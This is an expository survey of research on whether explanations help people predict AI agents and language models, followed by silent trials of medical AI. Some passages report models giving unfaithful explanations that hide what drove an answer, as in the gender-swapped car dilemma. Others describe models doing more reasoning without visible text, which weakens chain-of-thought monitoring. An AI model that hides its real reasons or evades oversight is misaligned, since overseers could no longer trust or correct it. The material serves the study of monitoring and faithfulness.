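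Suppose viewers see three clips in which the agent moves right from a white tile to a blue one. They then have to predict its move from a white tile with a blue tile to its left. Viewers who copy what they saw will predict "right", because that is what the agent did on white tiles, while viewers who infer a goal will predict "left", because its goal seems to be reaching blue tiles. The clips support both predictions. If the agent has learned only to go right, the first prediction is correct, even though the second comes from a more thoughtful theory.

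Lage and colleagues gave 147 people a summary of an agent's choices and asked them to predict nine more. Some saw an agent choosing drugs for simulated HIV patients, with the disease and drug names disguised, and others saw an agent moving around a grid of coloured tiles. Participants then described how they had made their predictions. In the drug task, 78% described copying and only one person described inferring a goal. In the grid task, 15% described copying and 27% described inferring a goal, such as "always working towards a blue square". The other answers in the grid task were too vague to classify.

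On the grid, the 20 people who mentioned a goal predicted 66% of the moves correctly, and the 11 who mentioned copying predicted 27%. Guessing would give 20%. The groups were small, and because people chose their own approach, the goal group may just have been better at the puzzle. Some people inferred the wrong kind of goal. One thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had explained that only tile colours mattered.

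Clips can be chosen to suit the viewer. In the drug task, people predicted 45% of the choices correctly after seeing examples selected for learning by copying, and 33% after seeing examples selected to reveal the agent's goal. On the grid, the selection made no difference. Viewers differ even within one task, so no single set of clips is likely to suit everyone.

### Adding an explanation

A written explanation can reduce how much the viewer has to guess. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to imitate an agent. They then took the branch that led to a given decision, such as "room 3 unexplored, so go east", and had a language model put it into plain words.

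They tested the explanations on 29 people using a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with no explanation, and were not significantly different from the odds with a human expert's explanations.

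The researchers also tried explanations that a language model wrote from raw examples of the agent's behaviour, without the tree. The odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with these. Compared with no explanation, the tree-based ones raised the odds only fourfold, which suggests that people predicted worse with the raw-example explanations than with none. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two versions and could not reliably spot false statements in either. Some acknowledged in interviews that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it as equally good or better.

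Language models can also infer the wrong goal. Some moves made sense both for an engineer who clears rubble at once and for one who explores every room first, and GPT-4 tended to assume the engineer was clearing rubble. When the engineer was exploring, GPT-4 named its strategy correctly in 90% of these ambiguous cases with the tree and in none without it.

The tree only imitates the agent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how the agent actually decides. Predicting the next move is also a limited test. Gyevnar and Towers note that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone can predict each step without understanding the larger plan. They recommend also asking people about the agent's goals.

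### Questioning a simulator

AXIS, presented by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, bases its explanations on experiments instead of a record. It connects a language model to a driving simulator. The model can add or remove a vehicle, make one act differently, or query what a vehicle was doing at a given time. It has up to ten rounds of queries before it writes its explanation.

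In one scene, a user asks why a car moved to the left lane. A model removed the vehicle merging ahead of it, and the car did not change lanes. Another forced the car to stay in its lane, and it had to slow down sharply. This is the same logic as rewriting the calm refund request in angry words, except that the language model takes the manager's role. The model can create situations that no recording contains, but it still has to find the right change.

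The evaluation covered ten driving scenes and five language models, with another language model, Claude 3.5, scoring the explanations in place of people. AXIS raised the rated correctness of the explanations for all five models, but its effect on how well Claude could predict the car's next action was mixed. Claude's accuracy was 53% without any explanation. With GPT-4.1's explanations, it rose from 59% to 73% when GPT-4.1 could use the simulator, but with DeepSeek-V3's it fell from 59% to 45%. Each figure has a standard error of around ten percentage points, so these changes could be due to chance. The scores also somewhat overstate AXIS's performance, because they come from the round of each explanation that Claude itself rated best.

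### Testing explanations by repairing the agent

In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed measuring instead whether an explanation helps someone fix a broken agent. The proposal has no results yet. A language model that writes code would receive a deliberately damaged agent and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly while trying to repair the agent. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair recovers. If the damaged agent earns 20 points, the healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.75. If the model scores 0.6 without any explanation, the method is credited with the difference, 0.15.

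Comparing the methods with giving no explanation matters because Rachum and colleagues expect some methods to do harm. They predict that, for at least one fault, a method will report a real symptom that is not the cause, and the repair will be worse than it would have been without help. They also caution that a method that helps a language model may not help a person, and propose interviewing about 12 programmers to check.

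HIGHLIGHTS and AXIS are on the list of methods to test, and one of the planned faults looks difficult for HIGHLIGHTS. The agent collects treasure on a grid, where a large treasure is worth 10, a small one 1, and a pit −5. The fault makes the agent short-sighted by multiplying a reward by 0.3 for each step of delay, instead of 0.99. To this agent, a large treasure four steps away is worth 10 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.08 and a small one next to it is worth 0.3, so it takes the small one. Those values differ by only about 0.2, while a neighbouring pit is worth −1.5, so HIGHLIGHTS would probably fill its summary with clips of the agent skilfully avoiding pits.

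## Predicting a language model from its own explanation

To find out why the treasure collector settled for a small prize, a reviewer has to study its values or change its surroundings. She can ask a language model to explain its answer and get a fluent reason in seconds, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and *plausible* if it convinces the people who read it. Nobody can yet follow a large model's calculations closely enough to compare them with its explanation, so researchers usually test faithfulness through behaviour. If an explanation is faithful, a reader should be able to use it to predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question.

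### Omnivores and chopsticks

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Yanda Chen and colleagues designed such a test for explanations in ordinary language. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. From this sensible explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

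For each explanation, a language model writes several related follow-up questions. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and work out what the model should answer to each follow-up. The researchers then ask the model the follow-ups.

Readers may disagree about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues told them to ask whether it logically entails an answer. If a model explains that "omnivores can use chopsticks", it should answer yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. If it explains only that omnivores can eat meat, nothing follows about chopsticks, and the researchers drop the question. *Simulation precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer:

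precision = matching answers ÷ follow-up questions that the explanation settles

Suppose a reader has ten follow-up questions and can infer the model's answers to six of them from its explanation. If the model gives the inferred answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%.

To answer the pig question, the reader relied on her own knowledge that pigs are omnivores. A model that classed pigs as herbivores would answer no, consistently with its explanation, yet the test would count a mismatch. Chen and colleagues accepted this because checking what the model believes for every question would be slow and difficult. They told readers to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to fill the gaps with human knowledge. This suits people who have to work with the model, since they will use their own knowledge to predict it. But low precision can then result from either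 an unfaithful explanation or a mistaken belief, such as that pigs are herbivores, and the score does not distinguish between them.

On yes-or-no factual questions, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77% and GPT-4's between 81% and 84%. Precision was similar whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards, which is surprising if the earlier reasoning guides the answer. The test could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when models had to justify the answer they had not chosen.

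People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although the raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make them more precise.

### Guessing without the explanation

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predicted the answers without an explanation, so the 80% figure does not show how much the explanations contributed. Hase and Bansal included that comparison in their 2020 study of algorithm-generated explanations for small neural networks. They gave 32 trained undergraduates film reviews that one network had rated positive or negative, and census records that another had used to predict whether a person earned over $50,000.

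In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a network's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the network's decisions on the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted how the network would classify an edited version of a case they had seen, first without an explanation of its original decision and then with one.

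The networks correctly classified 81% of the reviews and 83% of the records. A student who ignored the network and always judged the review correctly would match the network's answer on about four in five reviews in an ordinary sample, but on only half of Hase and Bansal's balanced test items.

Under these conditions, most of the explanations did little to improve predictions. Of the five methods, one significantly improved predictions on the census records, by 11 percentage points, and another improved counterfactual predictions by about 10 points. In one example, the network had rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. The edited review began "A teary film". Knowing that "bittersweet" is enough for a positive rating does not tell a reader how the network will rate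 a review without that word. After students had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were correct.

### Testing models' own explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a comparison missing from Chen and colleagues' test, between predictions made with and without the model's explanation. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, then predicted it again after seeing the robot's explanation. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups produced in different ways. One method changed a quantity, turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

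The explanations made people's predictions more accurate. They also helped two language models that did the same task, raising the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve. Some of the improvement may come from the models attempting more predictions, because they could decline to predict when they had too little information. On one set of questions, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, lower than a coin toss would be expected to achieve.

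The most extensive case for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Each changed question described another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two details. Five language models predicted the answers with and without the explanations, and the researchers calculated what they call the normalized simulatability gain:

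gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 30% of the errors (0.09/0.30), a gain of 30%. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. Accuracy rose by roughly 4 to 11 percentage points.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to wrong predictions. One such explanation concerned a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

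Mayne and colleagues found little sign outside the dilemma that models mostly hide social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most likely to mislead if the changed question altered the person's education or occupation. Changing the person's sex, race or age did not affect the risk. The models seem to have had the most trouble describing how they used the details that mattered most to the task.

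### Written reasons and important words

A reviewer can also find out what influenced an answer without asking the model, by removing or altering parts of the input and listing the parts that affected the answer most. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared such lists with models' own explanations. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to 1,204 further questions about the same passages. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers GPT-5 mini predicted exactly, compared with having no explanation.

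| What the reader received | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Short justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Single words gave the reader too little context, while whole sentences helped considerably. Having another language model rewrite the list of influential parts as a fluent sentence added only about two points.

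Step-by-step reasoning did best here, although Chen and colleagues, and Hong and Roth in their earlier study, had found it no better than a justification written after the answer. The task may explain the difference, since reasoning about a passage can help a reader understand it. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the reader one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by 18 on average, so about three quarters of the benefit had little to do with Llama in particular.

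### Readers that skip the explanation

Most of these experiments use language models as readers because people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that such readers can score well without using the explanation. The readers predicted the output of programs that classify texts, for example by topic or emotion. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, they scored above 70% on several datasets.

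The researchers balanced the cases as Hase and Bansal did, so that the program was right in half of them and a reader that always gave the right category would score 50%. To reach 70%, a reader must also match at least 40% of the program's mistakes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Language models evidently make many of the same mistakes as the programs they are predicting, so balancing the cases offers less protection against them than against a reader that is always right.

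One comparison of explanation methods used short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method described what the program associated with dentists using terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor", which would be little help in recognising a dentist. Readers scored an average of 71.2% with either method.

Hiding the category names created a different problem. If the categories are called Class 0 and Class 1, an explanation can raise the score just by revealing that Class 0 means surgeon. Poché and colleagues built a mock explanation that revealed only the category names, and it scored higher than every genuine method. They recommend including a mock explanation like this in future tests, using several readers, and adding more cases where the program is wrong.

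This criticism weakens Mayne and colleagues' result less than it might seem. A reader who ignores the explanation makes the same predictions with and without it, so the measured gain is zero and explanations look less useful than they are. The stronger objection is that an explanation may help by teaching the reader about heart disease rather than about the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped readers more, even when the other model was stronger, so they carry some information about the particular model. Hong and Roth swapped reasoning between models, and their results suggest that the model-specific part of the benefit may be modest.

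Mayne and colleagues also object to the follow-up questions in Chen and colleagues' test. In one, a model has compared the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier, and the reader must predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. She can understand the explanation perfectly and still fail, because she does not know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Follow-up questions that differ from the original in only a detail or two largely avoid this problem, but they provide less information about how the model answers questions that differ more.

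The two results are compatible, because an explanation can raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 80% and still leave her wrong one time in five. On the evidence so far, a model's explanation is worth reading, mainly for ideas about what to test next. Even the most helpful explanations left about two thirds of the readers' errors in place, and a misleading explanation contains no sign that it is misleading.

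Chance also affects these scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, points out that a model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question, so some of the mismatches they counted may come from this random variation.

### Training models to explain themselves

If a good explanation lets a reader predict the model, developers can reward models for writing such explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this by comparing a model's answers to questions with and without an added cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The training rewarded reasoning that acknowledged the cue when it had changed the answer and did not attribute the answer to the cue when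 it hadn't. When the reasoning did not meet this standard, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence explicitly.

With planted cues, a score that combines detections and false alarms rose by 35 points. On more general questions, where the reader had to predict answers about related topics, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for it. The model may just have learned to mention the planted cue, which is a single known item. General questions have no such item, so a useful explanation would have to convey how the model handles the whole subject.

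Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes of a model's behavior that nobody had planted. Their program collects 30 answers to the same prompt, picks out something odd in them, and edits the prompt to see which changes make it stop. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. When the program renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30, so the familiar names had apparently caused it. The shop's manager tested her refund agent the same way, except that she chose the edits herself.

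Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results in two ways. Models trained to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour got better at it, and the improvement extended to new sources of prompts and to planted cues. Training models to write explanations had weaker and mixed effects, perhaps partly because of the training material. The researchers had measured whether each edit changed the behaviour, but the explanations were a language model's interpretation of the experiments, and they expect that many were partly wrong or missed an important cause.

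Tools that describe a model's internal activity did not help either. A language model used three such tools to predict how edits would affect another model's behaviour, and none made its predictions better than reading the transcript alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the odd behaviour, but hardly ever linked them as cause and effect. One tool's descriptions included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

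### Reasoning that needs no writing

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, the chain of thought has to contain some of the working, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. This makes it better evidence of the model's logic than a justification written afterwards. Developers rely heavily on chains of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that checking this reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than checking only actions and outputs, but warned that the advantage might not last.

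Models can now do much more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, without letting them write out any reasoning. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that each model completed half the time. That length doubled roughly every year, reaching just over three minutes for GPT-5.5, according to the abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

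OpenAI's next generation of models went well beyond that. In September 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported safety researchers' concern that GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published measurements in December. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The earlier models that AISI tested had managed problems of about six minutes at most, so the increase is nearly three doublings.

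The visible text still matters because developers typically have one AI model review another's actions together with its written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). But in the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make such review possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

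Much of the change seems to come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing as they get better at predicting text during initial training, and that some architectural changes add to this improvement. Later training, by trial and error or on text generated by other models, can also give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. As developers make models more capable, written reasoning is therefore likely to become a less complete record of how the models reach their answers.

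A clerk can settle a refund decision in under a minute, and a current model can do so without any visible steps, so the agent's written reasoning need not include the considerations that actually led to its decision. The reasoning may still describe the decision accurately. Mayne and colleagues found that models' written reasoning, like the explanations they wrote for users, helped readers predict the models' answers. But the manager has to test whether the real considerations are in this agent's reasoning.

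### What a correct prediction supports

Suppose the refund agent justifies a payment with "purchased within 30 days", and the manager uses this reason to predict its answers to altered requests. Assume she would be right 95% of the time if the reason is a good guide to the agent's decisions, and 75% of the time if it is useless and she guesses from the agent's earlier answer. Each correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the reason is a good guide by 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. Ten correct predictions in a row make the odds about 11 times higher, but one wrong prediction more than cancels the effect of six correct ones.

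The percentages are invented, but whatever the real figures, the manager learns little from correct predictions she could have made without the explanation. She learns most from requests where the explanation changes her prediction, such as the angry message on day 41.

Success is evidence about requests similar to those she tried. She varied the date and the wording for kettles, so she can be fairly confident about toasters, but less confident about gift cards or a customer who writes in another language.

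An explanation that predicts the agent's decisions tells the manager less about how the agent reaches them. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not as an account of the model's internal computation. The refund agent might never use the purchase date. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, a high number means a recent purchase, and an agent that relies on the number will grant and refuse refunds just as the 30-day rule requires. "Purchased within 30 days" would then predict its decisions very well. Testing the explanation on past requests would not reveal the difference, because the date and the number change together. The manager could find out by changing the date and keeping the number the same. Otherwise, she may discover it only when a new order system restarts the numbers from one and the agent begins refusing refunds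 for recent purchases.

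## Silent trials in hospitals

Medical AI systems have done well on old patient records and then badly on new patients, much as the refund agent would fail after the order numbers restarted. Some hospitals therefore test a new system in a silent trial, a shadow run in which clinicians treat current patients without seeing the system's output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for this kind of trial, including "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial".

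### From frozen model to outcome

The developers first freeze the model so that all the results come from one version. The hospital then runs it on each new case as the data arrive and stores its output where clinicians can't see it. The clinicians decide as usual, and the hospital records their decisions too. Once the outcomes are clear, researchers compare both sets of decisions with what happened and study the cases where the model's output differed from the clinicians' decisions.

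*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a simple example from Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted how long the patient would stay at each of 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services in the first half of 2024. The researchers could check each prediction once the patient went home. Running a model live can also expose practical faults. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that the data a model needs may not arrive reliably, or that its answer may come too late to be useful.

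Hiding the output protects patients from a faulty system and keeps clinicians' decisions independent of it, which avoids automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine). *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* gives both reasons for hiding a system's results from staff in Britain's National Health Service. Hidden output also can't affect the outcomes the system predicts. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after its development. One showed that a successful model can appear to get worse once clinicians act on its warnings, because they prevent some of the events it predicted.

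The clinicians' decisions still affect the outcomes. Suppose the system would have sent a patient home, but surgeons operated and she recovered. Her recovery doesn't show whether she needed the operation. Researchers may have to ask a panel of specialists who was right or rely on further laboratory tests. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests both for software that reads tissue samples.

Agents that take a series of actions are harder to test in a silent trial. If a hospital agent would have ordered a blood test and the doctor didn't, there is no result for the agent to act on. From then on, the agent is responding to the doctor's course of treatment, which it would not have chosen. The systems in the silent trials described here make a single prediction from each set of data, so researchers can compare them with clinicians case by case.

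### What 90% agreement can hide

In a hypothetical trial, clinicians make a yes-or-no decision about each of 100 patients, such as whether to operate, and later evidence shows that they were right about 90. Two systems run silently on the same patients, and each agrees with the clinicians in 90 cases.

| Number of patients | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 89 | 81 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 9 |
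| Only the system right | 9 | 1 |
| Only the clinicians right | 1 | 9 |
| **Agreement** | **90** | **90** |
| **Clinicians right** | **90** | **90** |
| **System right** | **98** | **82** |

When System A disagrees with the clinicians, it is right nine times out of ten, so a hospital would benefit from reviewing those patients again. System B is wrong in nine of its ten disagreements. Clinicians who deferred to it would make 18 mistakes instead of ten.

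The gap in accuracy between system and clinicians comes entirely from the ten cases where they disagreed. System A was right in nine of these and the clinicians in one, so System A made eight more correct decisions overall. But a researcher who studied only System B's disagreements with the clinicians would miss the nine patients both got wrong. To find those patients, she would have to check the outcomes of the cases where System B and the clinicians agreed.

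Ten disagreements are also very few. If each side were equally likely to be right, the system would still be right in at least seven of the ten about one time in six, though in at least nine only about one time in 93. A hospital may therefore need to run the trial for months to collect enough disagreements. It also has to consider how serious they are, because one missed emergency can outweigh several needless scans.

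### The hydronephrosis model

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that failed its first trial completely. They developed it at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys when urine doesn't drain properly. Many cases resolve without treatment, but others need surgery. To find out which, doctors usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have painful invasive tests. The model was meant to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys had an obstruction that required surgery.

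The development data contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. On a random fifth of these, the model achieved an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so guessing would give 0.50. The model flagged 92% of obstructed kidneys (its *sensitivity*) and left 69% of unobstructed kidneys unflagged (its *specificity*).

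The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Clinicians treated children as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions. On 523 new scans, the model's AUROC was 0.50. It flagged every kidney as obstructed, including all 387 that weren't. If clinicians had relied on it, they might have sent many healthy children for further tests or surgery.

Clinicians and engineers looked for differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. The team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, but this barely helped. They then found that the development images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Putting the new images through the original preparation steps did not solve the problem, but the team fixed it by saving the prepared images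 as JPEGs and loading them again.

| Model and data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, development data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, first trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Images also re-saved as JPEGs, first trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained model, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

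The model's answers depended on the scan's file format, which a surgeon doesn't need to know to interpret the scan. Nobody could have discovered this from the development data, because every scan in it had the same format. The test data came from the same collection, so the model's score on it didn't reveal the problem either.

The AUROC of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had tried several repairs on the same scans and kept the one that worked. They therefore retrained the model on the old and new data together and tested it on 711 further scans in a second silent trial. The AUROC of 0.91 in that trial is better evidence that the repair worked.

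The second trial also shows that agreement can be a poor measure of a model's performance when a condition is rare. Surgeons operated on the kidneys in only 75 of the 711 scans. The model's sensitivity and specificity imply that its predictions matched the surgeons' decisions in about 59% of cases. A model that never predicted surgery would have matched them in 89% of cases but missed every child who had an operation. Agreement was low partly because the team chose a threshold that would catch at least 90% of obstructed kidneys, accepting more false alarms in return.

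Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. They acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the family's preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. If surgeons operated on a child who would have recovered without surgery, a correct prediction by the model would count as an error. The trial could show that the model no longer predicted what surgeons did, but not which of the surgeons' decisions were mistaken.

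### Outcomes without reasons

Melissa McCradden, who leads an international effort to set standards for silent trials, has called them the "algorithm graveyard", according to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*. A review led by Lana Tikhomirov found no formal guidelines for the trials and wide variation in what they measured, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used measures with little clinical value, and others reported the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in a clinic.

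In the London and Toronto trials, researchers compared the model's predictions with the length of stay or the decision to operate, but did not compare its reasons with the clinicians'. A model can therefore do well in a silent trial for a reason no clinician would accept. One study in El Arab and colleagues' review found that a model's apparent accuracy could partly reflect which hospital its patients attended and how common the disease was there. A silent trial across the same hospitals might not expose this, because the shortcut would still work.

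Another study in that review tested an AI system that writes out its reasoning about radiology cases. In some cases, the system reasoned correctly but still reached the wrong conclusion. El Arab and colleagues class this as a safety study done before deployment, not as evidence from live monitoring.

The aim of McCradden's project is for silent trials to assess more than accuracy, including how people would work with the system. To compare reasons as well, a hospital could ask clinicians to note the main reason for each decision. They would have to do this before seeing the system's output, or they might adopt its reasons as their own.

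### Who should answer first

A silent trial can't show what happens once clinicians see the system's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with each X-ray. The other eight had to record their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

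| | Saw the AI's answers at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on clear findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The "clear" findings are the ones radiologists were least likely to disagree on. Overall agreement is a poor guide because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time, more often than either group of radiologists. The difference between the groups is easier to see in the findings the AI flagged.

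The AI displayed a red triangle when its confidence in a finding reached 60%. Radiologists who saw its answers immediately reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers reported 25% and 40%. Some increase is expected, since findings with higher confidence are more likely to be real. The larger increase in the first group suggests *anchoring*, in which people give too much weight to the first answer they see. The effect was small for life-threatening findings, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over them.

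Those who answered first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that had initially differed from the AI's. They therefore avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed some of its good advice. The AI was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for those who saw its answer at once and 90% for those who answered first. With 19 participants, the study was too small to establish whether the difference between the two groups was real. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not take longer.

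Physicians in a later experiment were much more willing to revise their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians difficult written cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to discuss diagnoses. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after consulting it, which was not significantly different from 85%. GPT-4 gave them a comparison of its reasoning with theirs, including criticisms of both. That may have been more persuasive than a red triangle, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

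The physicians also influenced the AI. When they answered first, they pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers. Yet in 48% of a sample of these cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's. When GPT-4 answered first, only 3% of its lists included all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked on the same case separately.

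If a language model in a silent trial reads the patient's notes after the doctor has written a diagnosis there, some of its agreement with her may be copying. For a fair comparison, researchers have to give the model only what the doctor knew before she decided, and the doctor must not see the model's answer. Once both answers are recorded, the doctor and the model can discuss the case without affecting the comparison.

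### When nobody can say who was right

Waiting for the outcome doesn't help in judging some decisions. A medic who has time to treat only one of two badly wounded patients may have to choose between a member of her own unit and a stranger. Whatever happens to the patients, experienced medics may still disagree about whom she should have treated.

The US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs a research programme on such decisions called *In the Moment*. It tries to build AI systems that decide as a particular person or group would. Turek (2024), who works at DARPA, explains that the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The researchers therefore measure how closely a system resembles someone and whether that person would let it decide.

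They describe people by a few attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- merit focus, or how far someone prioritises patients according to their responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how far she favours patients from her own military unit
- personal safety, or how much weight she gives to her own safety
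- search or stay, or how far she prioritises looking for more casualties over treating those she has found

The researchers infer a person's attributes from her choices in a series of scenarios. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an earlier set of scenarios for testing AI systems in the same way. Each decision reflects a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion. The system has to choose the decision that fits the person it is imitating, so the correct answer depends on the person.

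DARPA (2022) planned to show triage professionals the decisions of a system aligned with particular people, a baseline system and a human, without revealing which was which, and ask whom they would delegate to. McVay and colleagues have since reported results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When they had to choose between a system aligned with a person's attributes and a baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time. Closer alignment with the participant's own choices made this preference stronger.

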